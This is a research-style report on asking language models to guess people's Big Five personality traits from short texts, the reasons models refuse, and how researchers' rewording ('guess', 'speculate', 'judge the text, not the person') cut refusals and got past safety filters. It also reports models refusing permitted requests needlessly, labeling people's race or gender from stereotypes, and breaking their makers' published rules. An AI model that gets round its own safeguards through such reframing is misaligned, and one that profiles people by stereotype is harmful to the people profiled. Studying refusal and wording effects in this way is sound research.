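# Asking Language Models to Speculate About People's Personality Traits, and Why They Sometimes Refuse

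## What the request asks for, and the ways a model can respond

Personality inference means estimating a person's traits from what they wrote or said, without giving them a questionnaire. Psychologists and computer scientists had been trying to do this with purpose-built software for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, anyone has been able to paste a few sentences into a chatbot and ask about the writer's openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the "Big Five" traits in psychology's standard model of personality. Some chatbots name the traits, some do so with reservations and some decline. A small difference in wording, such as asking the model to "speculate", can change which response the user gets.

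The following statement is an invented example of what a user might paste in:

> I moved to a new city for work last spring. Most evenings I cook for myself and read, though I play five-a-side on Thursdays. I still haven't unpacked every box. I ring my sister every Sunday, and I worry about money more than I probably need to.

Suppose the user then asks the model to rate the writer "high" or "low" on each of the Big Five traits. The replies below, also invented, show four ways a model can respond.

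| Kind of reply | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Plain label | Openness high, conscientiousness low, extraversion low, agreeableness high, neuroticism high. |
| Hedged answer | Neuroticism is probably high, given the worry about money. Extraversion is probably low, although the weekly football points the other way. |
| Abstention | These sentences do not show whether the writer is high or low on any of the five traits. |
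| Refusal | I can't profile someone's personality from their messages. That could be unfair to them. |

A label is a category, such as "high" or "low", for a single trait. A hedged answer gives a label and marks it as uncertain. An abstention gives no label because the text does not support one, whereas a refusal declines the task because the model should not do it. With more text, such as fifty pages of the writer's diary, a model that had abstained might give a label, but a model that had refused would still refuse.

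Real replies can mix these types of response. In *PersonalityChat*, Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to label about 5,000 short personas, each with four to six personal statements much like the ones above. They report that unless the request mentioned a "rough speculation", the model tended to refuse on the ground that nobody can label people from so little data, which is a reason for abstaining. When it did answer, it could choose "probably low", "probably high" or "no clues" for each trait, and it usually gave a mix. For a swim coach with a traditional mother and a taste for death metal, it chose probably high openness, probably low agreeableness and no clues for the rest. Personas received an average of 2.3 labels out of a possible five.

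The researchers' instructions also shape the reply. Amin, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*, forbade the model to write phrases like "My guess is..." and accepted only the bare label, so we can't tell from their data how sure the model was. The prompt in *Revealing Personality Traits* (2024), a dataset of dialogues, offers "uncertain" beside "high" and "low", so the model may abstain. Where a study doesn't allow this, researchers tend to count abstentions as invalid output, meaning any reply they could not score. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, accepted only replies that began with a 0 or a 1, and their single count of invalid outputs covered several kinds of failure. When they read a sample of the failures by hand, they found safety filters at work in GPT-4, while the small model Phi-3 produced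 a mixture of rambling text and complaints about missing context.

### The Big Five and the questionnaire behind them

Each of the five traits is a scale, and everyone falls somewhere on it. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers organisation and self-discipline, and extraversion covers sociability and assertiveness. Agreeableness covers empathy and cooperation. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety, sadness and other negative emotions.

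Two of these names mislead people outside psychology. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" because "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis in everyday English. They renamed openness "open-mindedness" because lay readers often take "openness" to mean sociability. A chatbot user who reads "high neuroticism" may well take it as a clinical judgment, which personality researchers don't intend.

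The usual way to place someone on the scales is to have them rate themselves. The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a public-domain collection of questionnaire items, and its 50-item version has ten short phrases for each trait. Respondents rate how accurately each phrase describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). For extraversion, five phrases indicate high extraversion ("Am the life of the party") and five indicate low extraversion ("Don't talk a lot"). The scorer reverses the ratings for the low-extraversion phrases, so that "very inaccurate" counts as 5, and then adds up all ten ratings for a score between 10 and 50. If the writer of the invented statement chose "moderately inaccurate" for the five high-extraversion phrases and "moderately accurate" for the five low-extraversion ones, each answer would count as 2 and the score would be 20.

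These answers are the person's self-report, which is the usual standard for judging an inference from text. Under the IPIP instructions, people describe themselves as they generally are, compared with others of the same sex and roughly the same age. Respondents can draw on years of their own behaviour, but a model given four sentences about cooking and unpacked boxes has to guess both how the person generally behaves and who the comparison group is.

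Researchers mostly check a model's guesses against self-reports using the correlation, r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relation. It ranges from -1 to 1. At 1, the scores rise together along an exact straight line; at 0, they have no straight-line relation; and below 0, one tends to fall as the other rises. A model can reach 1 even if it rates everyone exactly one point too low. It can also score 0 despite getting the average right, if it mixes up the people, which is why Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, went beyond comparing averages and distributions.

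Self-report has its own errors. Some people agree with almost any phrase put to them, so Soto and John balanced the items in their questionnaire, the BFI-2, to cancel out this habit. People also answer differently on different days. The trial protocol *Effect of MDMA-assisted therapy on mood and anxiety symptoms in advanced-stage cancer*, which uses the BFI-2, gives the questionnaire's retest reliability as 0.76, roughly the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Even repeating the questionnaire would therefore produce a correlation well below 1. *Bridging eastern and western personality frameworks* (2026) treats the BFI-2 as a framework for comparison and "not as an error-free gold standard".

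Some studies instead base the "true" traits on observers' judgments. Amin, Cambria and Schuller (2023), in *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?*, tested ChatGPT on transcripts of 15-second videos. Observers had watched pairs of clips and judged which speaker showed more of each trait. A model that does well on such data has matched strangers' first impressions, which may differ from what the speakers would report about themselves.

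### How a score becomes "high" or "low"

Calling a score of 20 out of 50 "low" requires choosing a cut-off, and there is no agreed one. IPIP suggests computing the mean and standard deviation in a comparable group and calling everyone within half a standard deviation of the mean "average". If scores are normally distributed, about 38% of people then count as average, 31% as low and 31% as high. On the same page, IPIP warns against sorting people into categories at all if the full score is available.

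The request for "high or low" leaves out the average group, which on that scheme is the largest of the three. Researchers who need two categories often use a median split, which labels everyone above the sample's middle score high and everyone below it low. If the median for extraversion is 30.5, someone who scores 31 gets the same label as someone who scores 50 and the opposite label from someone who scores 30. *Seven Pervasive Statistical Flaws in Cognitive Training Interventions* lists lost information, lost statistical power and smaller effects among the results of median splits.

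If two measures follow a joint normal distribution, splitting one at the median multiplies their correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80, so a correlation of 0.40 drops to 0.32. The information in a sample is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, and 0.80 squared is 0.64, so the split loses about as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data. *Checking assumptions* (2026) gives the same figure in a discussion of sex and gender variables in health research. Labels also make a modest correlation hard to see in an individual case. If r is 0.3, close to the averages that Peters and Matz found, and a researcher splits both the model's scores and the self-reports at the median, the two labels will agree for about 60 people in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

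"High" also means different things in different studies. Di Cursi and colleagues used three datasets with yes-or-no labels. The label for conscientiousness applies to 51% of the texts in a collection of student essays, 52% of a set of Facebook users, and 18% of a large set of Reddit posts. For the Reddit posts, the researchers set the cut-off themselves, high enough to mark only strong cases. But their prompt for GPT-4 defined a 1 as "high or moderate" levels of the trait, so a model that followed it would give a 1 to a moderately conscientious Reddit user and be marked wrong. A chatbot user who asks for "high or low" usually doesn't specify a cut-off or comparison group, and the reply seldom supplies one.

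### Why anyone expects writing to carry personality

The lexical hypothesis, which dates from the late nineteenth century, holds that people coin words for the differences between people that matter to them, so a language's adjectives form a rough catalogue of traits. Psychologists derived the Big Five by finding which of those adjectives tend to describe the same people. But the hypothesis concerns the words people use to describe one another, so it does not imply that extraverts and introverts write differently about their weekends.

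Evidence for that came later, from studies that counted words. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) reviews earlier work in which people high in neuroticism used more negative-emotion words and agreeable bloggers wrote "hug" more often. It also analyses the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers who had taken personality tests. "Sick of" and "depressed" were more common among people high in neuroticism, and mentions of anime and manga were more common among introverts. These are tendencies across a large group, with about 200 messages per person. They suggest that a short statement carries some information about personality, though not necessarily enough to label every trait.

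### What the word "speculate" can change

Words like "speculate" and "guess" can change a request in three ways, and each affects the value of the answer differently.

Asking for a guess lowers the standard of evidence. When Amin, Cambria and Schuller put their question to ChatGPT directly, it often replied that it had too little information. They switched to "What is your guess" and added that the answer "does not have to be fully correct". The form of the question also mattered, since "Can you guess" could produce a reply beginning "No, I cannot accurately answer whether...". A lower standard lets the model give labels it would otherwise have withheld. If the model is at all more likely to abstain when evidence is weak, those extra labels should be worse on average than the ones it would have given anyway.

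The word "speculate" can also show that the user already knows the answer is uncertain, which gives the model less reason to attach a warning. Amin, Cambria and Schuller went further and told ChatGPT to leave warnings out. Omitting them may not make the label any worse, but if the user copies the label into an email or a spreadsheet, the copy won't include the caveat, which was only in the request.

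Finally, "speculate" can change how the model interprets the purpose of the request. A personality assessment resembles the work of a psychologist or a recruiter, while a guess sounds more like a parlour game. Di Cursi and colleagues got a similar effect without the word by telling their models, "You are evaluating the content of the text, not the person". They explain that many models decline tasks framed as psychological assessment. They still scored the replies against the traits of the people who had written the texts, so the new description made the task more acceptable to the models without changing how the answers were used.

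Lotfi and colleagues' prompt probably had all of these effects at once. It asked for a "rough speculation" on how someone "might score", and it allowed ChatGPT to answer "no clues" instead. They observed that the phrase was crucial, but we cannot tell from this which effect led ChatGPT to answer. The phrase is not always necessary. Peters and Matz told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each trait, and obtained scores for 1,000 Facebook users.

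It also matters whose text it is. Users who paste in their own writing can compare the label with what they know of themselves and dismiss it if it is wrong. Di Cursi and colleagues, who are otherwise wary of the technology, suggest letting people run such tools locally on their own data to limit the harm. A stranger, such as a job applicant, has usually not agreed to the inference and may never find out about it or have a chance to correct it. If the text is by a public figure, the name may have appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, so the label may reflect the person's reputation more than the text. The invented statement would read the same whether its author, a prospective landlord or a former partner pasted it in, and the model would normally have only the user's word for who did.

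## Experiments on how wording changes whether a model answers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that asks a model for someone's Big Five traits several times and changes only the verb, from "infer" to "guess" to "speculate". Lotfi and colleagues, and Amin, Cambria and Schuller, report noticing the effect of such words while getting ChatGPT to do a task, but they give no counts. Other researchers have counted how often models fail to answer when some other part of the request changes. Their results give a rough idea of how much wording can matter, though it is easy to mistake a model's failure to understand a request for a refusal.

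### Big Five labels with a short and a long prompt

The closest experiment is from November 2025, when Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small open models on 2,467 student essays, the collected Facebook updates of 250 people, and 14,221 Reddit posts. For each trait, the model had to answer 1 (present) or 0 (absent). The small models received both a short prompt, which only described the task, and a long one, which also described the trait and the typical behaviours of people who have it, and listed adjectives for high and low scorers. GPT-4 received only a short prompt, to save time and money. In total there were 135 experiments, 75 with short prompts (five models, three datasets, five traits) and 60 with the long one.

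The table gives the percentage of invalid outputs, with a range where the five traits differed.

| Model | Facebook, short | Facebook, long | Essays, short | Essays, long | Reddit, short | Reddit, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 | 9.6–11.2 | 0 | 80.2–84.8 | 0 | 2.4–3.4 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0–0.28 | 0.04–0.12 | 0.3–0.5 | 1.6–2.7 |
| Mistral | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.03–0.04 |
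| Gemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5–0.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 1.2 | not run | 1.13 | not run | 4.77 | not run |

The largest change by far is on the essays, where Phi-3's rate of invalid outputs fell from over 80% to zero with the long prompt. Phi-3, the smallest of the five models, more likely failed to follow a brief instruction when a long text came with it than was reluctant to answer, and the long prompt kept it on the task. It failed more often on longer texts (the median Reddit post has 25 words, the median Facebook collection about 318 and the median essay 726), whereas a model that abstained for lack of evidence should have done so least on the essays. On the Reddit posts, however, Llama 3.1 produced several times as many invalid outputs with the long prompt.

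GPT-4's failures look more like real refusals, because Di Cursi and colleagues traced the ones they inspected to safety filters. They write in their introduction that GPT-4 "often refuses or evades predictions", but their table shows that only 1% to 5% of its outputs were invalid. Elsewhere they write that its replies "contained no such errors", where "errors" refers to refusals and wordy answers. The Reddit figure is also uncertain, because the same table lists 679 invalid outputs for each trait, while a second table lists only 480 posts on which GPT-4 failed at all. The results for openness also leave out exactly 480 posts, so the true rate may be 3.4%.

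GPT-4's failure counts are also identical for all five traits. On the essays, it failed 28 times for each trait, and only 28 essays caused any failure, so the same 28 must have failed every time. Something in those essays probably set off the filter, whichever trait the researchers asked about. If GPT-4 had refused to profile people in general, it should have failed on far more of the texts, and it might have failed more often for neuroticism, which sounds the most clinical.

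Di Cursi and colleagues believe that models refuse less often when asked about the text instead of the person. They may be right, but they did not measure this effect separately. Their short prompt for the small models always included the instruction to judge the text, so there is no version without it to compare. GPT-4, the model that gave safety refusals, got a different short prompt without it. The long prompt also lacked it, and most invalid outputs disappeared anyway.

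With the long prompt, Phi-3 labelled about 2,000 more essays per trait than before. Its labels were correct for 55.9% of essays on conscientiousness and 54.5% on agreeableness, while giving everyone the more common label would have scored 50.8% and 53.1%. Di Cursi and colleagues set a minimum standard of 0.5 on F1 for both labels, and these were Phi-3's only two results on the essays that met it. F1 falls when a model misses people who belong under a label or includes people who don't. Only 13 of the 135 experiments met the standard. The best was Mistral's on agreeableness in the Facebook data, with 60.8% correct.

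Accuracy alone would have made some of the others look better than they were. GPT-4 was right about openness for 62.8% of the Facebook users, but 70% of the users had the trait, so a program that always answered 1 (has the trait) would have been right more often. The long prompt also made models more likely to answer 1, so they correctly identified more of the people who had a trait but wrongly assigned it to more of those who did not. A user who adds trait descriptions to get a usable reply may therefore also change the label the model gives.

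### Demanding an answer and inviting abstention

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) varied the wording more systematically on a related task. It asked 16 open models how a person of a given race, religion, gender or disability status would label a text, for example as offensive or not. The models were guessing a group member's judgment rather than an individual's traits, but both tasks invite stereotyping. Some requests left the form of the reply open, some asked for only a label, and some also required the model to pick one of the options. Each format had three phrasings.

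Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models refuse more when the format is open. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the open requests and Gemma2-9B refused 40%. Averaged over all three formats, their rates were 17% and 13%, about a third as high, so they must have refused almost none of the requests that demanded a label. But the two Llama 2 models refused more when the request demanded a label. The larger one refused 74% of the open requests and 87% overall, which implies a rate of about 94% when told to give only a label.

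The study's method of counting refusals may exaggerate the effect of the open format. Its program flagged any reply that began with a phrase on a list, which included "I cannot" and "No,". Most of the requests asked whether a certain person would classify the text in a certain way, so a reply beginning with "No," can be a valid answer, especially when the model is free to write a full sentence. The program also could not distinguish moral objections from complaints about missing context, so its count of refusals includes replies that this report calls abstentions.

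The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and then the wording. On average, models refused 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% of requests to rate politeness and 14.7% of requests to rate offensiveness. Individual models' refusal rates for rating offensiveness ranged from 0% to 87%. Wording still mattered. In the researchers' regression, the odds of refusal with one open phrasing were about a fifth of those with another, although the two differed in little more than grammar.

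Mentioning an identity greatly changed how often some models refused. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the offensiveness requests with a persona and none without one. If this carries over to personality inference, a user who mentions that the writer is Muslim or transgender may get a refusal where the same text alone would get a label. Refusal rates also changed between model generations, though not always in the same direction. Refusals almost vanished between Llama 2 and Llama 3.2, but Google's Gemma models refused more in their second generation than in their first. Wording that was necessary to get an answer from a model in 2023 may therefore make no difference with its successor.

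An instruction can also tell the model that it may decline to answer. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked for the questioner's gender, race, income, location and education. The prompt offered two categories for each attribute, such as "urban" and "rural", and no option to abstain. The researchers had removed questions with explicit demographic clues, so they counted every label as a mistake. GPT-5 still abstained nearly every time. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 labelled nearly every questioner. Qwen2.5-72B inferred education for over 95% of the questions but seldom inferred race or gender.

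Panda and colleagues then added an "Unknown" option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes. The models almost stopped labeling race and gender, though some still assigned a level of education. This is good evidence that a few lines of instruction can make models abstain instead of guessing. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell which one caused the drop in labeling.

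The presence of an option to abstain might itself explain much of the abstention. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic problems with definite answers. When they added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models picked it 34.5% of the time on average. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. The researchers then removed the third choice and repeated the problems that the models had skipped. The models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When asked why they had abstained, the models almost always said that the problem was unanswerable.

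A choice between "high" and "low" has the same two-way form, so some of the "no clues" labels that Lotfi and colleagues collected may result more from the presence of that option than from the persona. It would still be wrong to dismiss them all. Without the extra option, the models in the logic experiment got 79% of the full set right but did worse on the problems they had skipped when they had the option. So their abstentions did partly reflect difficulty, though less than one might assume.

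Permission to guess does not reliably produce a hedged answer either. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) tested ten video models on questions whose answers a clip showed outright, only hinted at or did not contain. With a plain prompt, the models gave a definite answer to at least 92.8% of the questions for which there were only hints. When a second prompt let them answer, guess or refuse, most refused more often, including on questions where the hints supported a guess. Only GPT-6.1 Terra guessed appropriately on about half of those. Lotfi and colleagues got better results with ChatGPT, so whether a model hedges when allowed to guess seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

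### Refusal rates from 2023 to 2026

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as age, income and location, though not personality. Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's Claude models refused 2.8% and Google's PaLM models refused 10.7%. Many of PaLM's refusals concerned comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, which may have set off an unrelated safety filter. As with GPT-4's repeated failures on the same 28 essays, some of the apparent reluctance to profile people was probably a reaction to what those people had written about.

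These rates give little evidence of how models would have responded to a blunter request. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts its prompt from Staab and colleagues, and the printed version already presents the task as guessing. Neither paper reports a comparison with a version that doesn't.

*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports one such comparison for images, in which refusals fell from 54.5% with a plain question to 1.2% with a reworded prompt. The researchers changed several things at once, so the drop can't be credited to any one word. It does show that, for at least some models of that period, wording could decide whether a request for personal attributes usually succeeded.

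Newer studies mostly concern identifying people, which is arguably more intrusive than describing their traits. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models anonymised records along with other information that could reveal who was in them. They described the task either as ordinary analysis or as an explicit attempt at re-identification. Under the ordinary description, they recorded no refusals, and Claude 4.5 linked 16 of 20 records to the right person. Claude 4.5's refusals stayed near zero overall, while GPT-5's reached 25% in one condition. Here the stated purpose seemed to affect whether models answered, which fits the idea that the word "speculate" makes models more willing partly because it makes a request sound less like an assessment.

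*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models "rarely refuse" to name the author of an anonymous text. The prompt asked for a best answer even if the model was unsure, so this too is a refusal rate for requests to guess. Claude Fable 5.2's refusals depended more on which of two access routes the researchers used than on which of two prompts. If today's models will usually try to name a writer, it would be surprising if they often declined to call one conscientious, but that is an extrapolation. There is still no refusal rate for Big Five requests to the models of late 2026.

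### How refusals go missing from the results

All of these numbers suffer from a selection problem. Most researchers want labels, so when a model won't give any, they adjust the prompt until it does, as Amin, Cambria and Schuller did with ChatGPT. Di Cursi and colleagues tightened the rules in the prompts for the small models to avoid refusals and wordy replies. They also dropped three other models, Zephyr, Falcon and Minerva, because they consistently failed to return a 0 or a 1. Researchers then publish refusal rates only for the prompts and models they kept, so readers don't see how often the others failed.

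The same habit can distort measured accuracy. Di Cursi and colleagues removed invalid outputs before scoring, so Phi-3's results with the short prompt are based on fewer than 500 of the 2,467 essays, and readers can't tell whether those were typical.

The logic problems show how much the scoring of abstentions matters. The models that Ling and colleagues tested got 79% right without an "Unknown" option. With the option, they answered only about 65% of the problems. They got about 91% of those right, which is about 60% of all the problems if abstentions count as errors. All three accuracy figures are defensible. A personality study that reported accuracy only on the questions a model answered would make a cautious model look much better than one that answers everything.

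Researchers can easily check whether leaving out refusals affects their results. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which studied models answering as people from various groups, excluded refusals from its main results. The highest refusal rate was 4.01%, for Llama-3.2-3B on a toxicity task. Counting the refusals as wrong answers did not change the ranking of the models. The ranking would very likely have changed with a refusal rate as high as Phi-3's 80%.

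### What a fair test would need

To test whether the word "speculate" affects whether a model answers, a researcher would have to fix the wordings in advance and report all of them, including any that produce only refusals. Each model would see the same statements with "infer", "guess" and "speculate". With each verb, the researcher would tell the model in separate requests that the statement comes from the user, a friend or a job applicant. Everything else should stay the same across these nine combinations, especially the answer options, because otherwise the test may measure the effect of an added option instead of the verb.

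Experiments on wording can accidentally change two things at once. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), researchers showed models a claim before asking them to answer from search results. When the claim appeared as a confident earlier reply by the assistant, Gemma abstained 31.9 percentage points less often with neutral evidence. When an insistent user made the claim, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often. The researchers note that they changed the speaker and the wording together, so they couldn't tell which mattered. An experiment on personality questions would have the same flaw if a polite user asked the model to "speculate" and a stern recruiter asked it to "assess."

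The researcher should also use one access route throughout and repeat at least some requests word for word, because a single refusal may be chance. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a study of requests to alter photographs of people, found that a model can refuse a prompt one time and not another.

People who don't know which wording produced a reply should then sort the replies into plain labels, hedged answers, abstentions and refusals. If a reply mixes these categories, they should classify its response to each trait separately. Earlier classifications help with the hard cases. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) distinguishes abstention from refusal by separating replies that lack necessary information from those that object to the task. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) treats softening phrases as compatible with refusal. "I'm afraid I don't think I can do this" sounds tentative, but it isn't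 a hedged answer because it contains no label. Garbled replies should be counted separately so that a model like Phi-3 doesn't appear to be refusing on principle when it has only failed to produce a coherent reply.

The number of requests depends on how rare refusals are. Suppose that a model refuses 5% of requests with "infer" and 1% with "speculate". For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives the number of requests per wording as

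n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.05 − 0.01)² ≈ 281.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With about 280 requests per wording, the researcher would expect 14 refusals with "infer" and 3 with "speculate". The formula is less accurate with such small counts, and a common correction raises the number of requests to about 330 per wording. To compare the wordings separately for each of the three kinds of writer, the researcher would need about 280 requests for each of the nine combinations of wording and writer, or about 2,520 per model. If the effect were as large as the one for images, fewer than ten requests per wording would be enough.

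These requests have to be about different statements. GPT-4 failed on the same 28 essays for every trait, so asking it about five traits gave no more information about refusals than asking about one. In such a case, 280 requests made up of 56 statements and five traits would give only as much information as 56 requests. Reusing each statement across the wordings does help, though. If "speculate" removes some refusals and never causes a new one, a paired comparison needs only about 200 statements.

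Testing whether the extra labels are accurate would take much more work. The people who wrote the statements would need to have filled in a Big Five questionnaire, and the researcher would compare their self-reports with the labels that a model gives when asked to "speculate" after refusing to "infer". If these labels matched the self-reports 60% of the time, against 50% by chance, the researcher would need about 195 of them to detect the difference. If changing the verb turns a refusal into an answer for only 4 requests in 100, collecting 195 such labels for a single trait would take nearly 5,000 statements.

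## Why models refuse, by the companies' rules and the models' own account

To learn why models refuse, rather than how often, we can look at the rules that AI companies publish and the reasons that models give when they decline. But the companies' rules rarely mention personality, and a model's stated reason is weaker evidence than it seems.

### OpenAI's rule about voices

The main exception concerns speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could listen to someone talk and answer aloud. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained the model to handle questions about a speaker, depending on whether the audio could support an answer. OpenAI called a conclusion an "ungrounded inference" if the audio alone could not establish it. Its examples include personality traits, intelligence, occupation, religious beliefs and criminal history. It used "sensitive trait attribution" for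 conclusions that the audio could plausibly support, such as the speaker's accent or nationality.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences, such as how intelligent a speaker is, and to hedge its answers about sensitive traits, such as a speaker's accent. For example, it should say that a speaker sounds British "based on the audio".

In OpenAI's tests, an early version of GPT-4o responded correctly to 60% of these requests and the released version to 84%. OpenAI gives a single figure for both types of request, so the errors could be guesses about people's intelligence, refusals to name an accent, or a mixture. OpenAI did report the two types separately for a related task, recognising a speaker by voice. The released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, but answered only 83% of those it should have answered, such as naming the source of a famous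 quotation. Training had reduced both kinds of error, but needless refusals remained more common.

The rule on personality probably doesn't carry over to text. OpenAI's definition depends on the evidence, and a person's words may hold evidence that the sound of their voice does not. OpenAI made this distinction for identifying speakers: GPT-4o could name someone if the words in the recording explicitly identified them, but not from their voice. Someone who talks for an hour about their worries gives some evidence of neuroticism, and would give much the same evidence by typing. With about 200 messages per person, as Schwartz and colleagues had, inferring personality starts to resemble inferring accent, for which OpenAI wanted a hedged answer. Inferring personality from four sentences about cooking and unpacked boxes is closer to judging intelligence from a voice.

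OpenAI's definition leaves open how strong the evidence must be. A correlation of 0.3 can't establish that a particular writer is neurotic, though it can make one label somewhat more likely than the other. If "establish" means anything like proof, nearly every personality inference is ungrounded, including those people make about their colleagues.

The system card also warns of two types of harm, which apply to text as much as to audio. Allocative harms occur when people lose something, such as a job, because of how a system has classified them. Representational harms occur when a system demeans or stereotypes people.

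### What users may not do

OpenAI also has rules for its customers. Its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, prohibit anyone from using its services to evaluate or classify individuals "based on their social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". The policy's examples are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. An earlier version had the same clause, and the changelog for the latest revision lists no change to it.

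The scope of this clause is unclear. Read literally, it covers using someone's traits to judge them, as when a recruiter ranks applicants by conscientiousness. A user who asks for Big Five labels is instead trying to infer the traits from the person's writing. But social media posts could count as social behaviour, and "profiling" would ordinarily include working out someone's personality from their messages. The clause has no exception for consent, although OpenAI makes one for facial recognition databases and another for using a person's likeness. On the broadest reading, users could not even ask about their own diaries, which OpenAI almost certainly does not intend. The wording resembles the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring, so OpenAI may have been thinking more of companies and governments than of people curious about their friends.

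Other parts of the policy are easier to apply. Customers may not automate high-stakes decisions about employment or housing without human review, so a landlord can't decide an application on a model's label alone. They may not use AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. They also may not offer others an AI tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

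A clear breach of these rules does not necessarily lead to a refusal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the usage policies set expectations for people, while a separate document, the Model Spec, describes how the models should behave. OpenAI can enforce its usage policies by monitoring accounts and withdrawing access, and users can appeal. A model has to respond immediately, based only on the conversation, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model rarely has full information about the user's situation or how the answer will be used.

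A recruiter who pastes in an applicant's cover letter and says that a friend wrote it may be breaking the policy, but nothing in the conversation gives the model a reason to refuse. A model may also refuse a request that the policy allows, so a refusal doesn't prove that the user broke a rule.

### What the companies want from their models

OpenAI has told its models to respect privacy since the first version of the Model Spec, in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Protect people's privacy" among the rules and "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. The October 2025 *Model Spec* includes a commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". It also gives sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake, and suggests expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage. Wrongly calling a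 job applicant neurotic would fit that example, so the passage supports a hedged answer over a plain label, but it gives no reason to refuse.

OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people surely include anyone whose messages someone else has pasted into a chatbot.

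The new version also puts more weight on privacy when it explains the purpose of "root" rules, which neither developers nor users can override. Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes the new emphasis on "exposing private personal information" and considers it a modest change for the worse.

The word "exposing" doesn't quite describe inferring a trait. Giving out someone's home address reveals a fact that was already on record somewhere, whereas labeling someone neurotic makes a new claim that may be false. If the claim is true, the person may have wanted to keep it private. None of these passages mentions personality, so a model trained to follow them would have to determine whether a guess counts as private information.

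Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which is Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 gives Claude a long list of values to weigh against one another, including access to information, individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance. Anthropic's usage policy restricts scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without consent where the law requires it. None of these provisions mentions the Big Five either. Consent would matter most under Google's wording and least under OpenAI's ban on classifying people, which has no exception for it.

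Published rules also don't reliably predict what a model will do. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own makers' documents. For each statement in a document, it generated 20 prompts, collected the model's replies and asked a model from the same company whether they complied. The compliance rate was about 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. For Google, the researchers used the rules of an older research chatbot called Sparrow. They chose prompts that would produce both good and bad replies, so these rates don't measure everyday behaviour. The judging was also imperfect. The judge models marked down replies that explained how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rule on emergencies called for only generic advice. Still, if a model breaks explicit rules this often under test, a vague commitment to privacy is weak evidence of how it will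 respond to a request for someone's personality traits.

### Five reasons for declining

When models explain a refusal, they can give five main reasons. The wordings in the table are invented, and the last column shows what would have to change for the reason to no longer apply.

| Reason | How a model might put it | What would meet the objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little evidence | "A few sentences aren't enough to judge anyone." | More of the person's writing |
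| No professional competence | "I'm not a psychologist." | An understanding that nobody wants a professional assessment |
| Privacy and consent | "She hasn't agreed to this." | The writer's agreement |
| Stereotyping | "I'd be relying on assumptions about people like him." | Evidence about the individual that outweighs any assumption about the group |
| Harmful use | "Someone could use this to turn down an applicant." | Limits on what happens to the answer |

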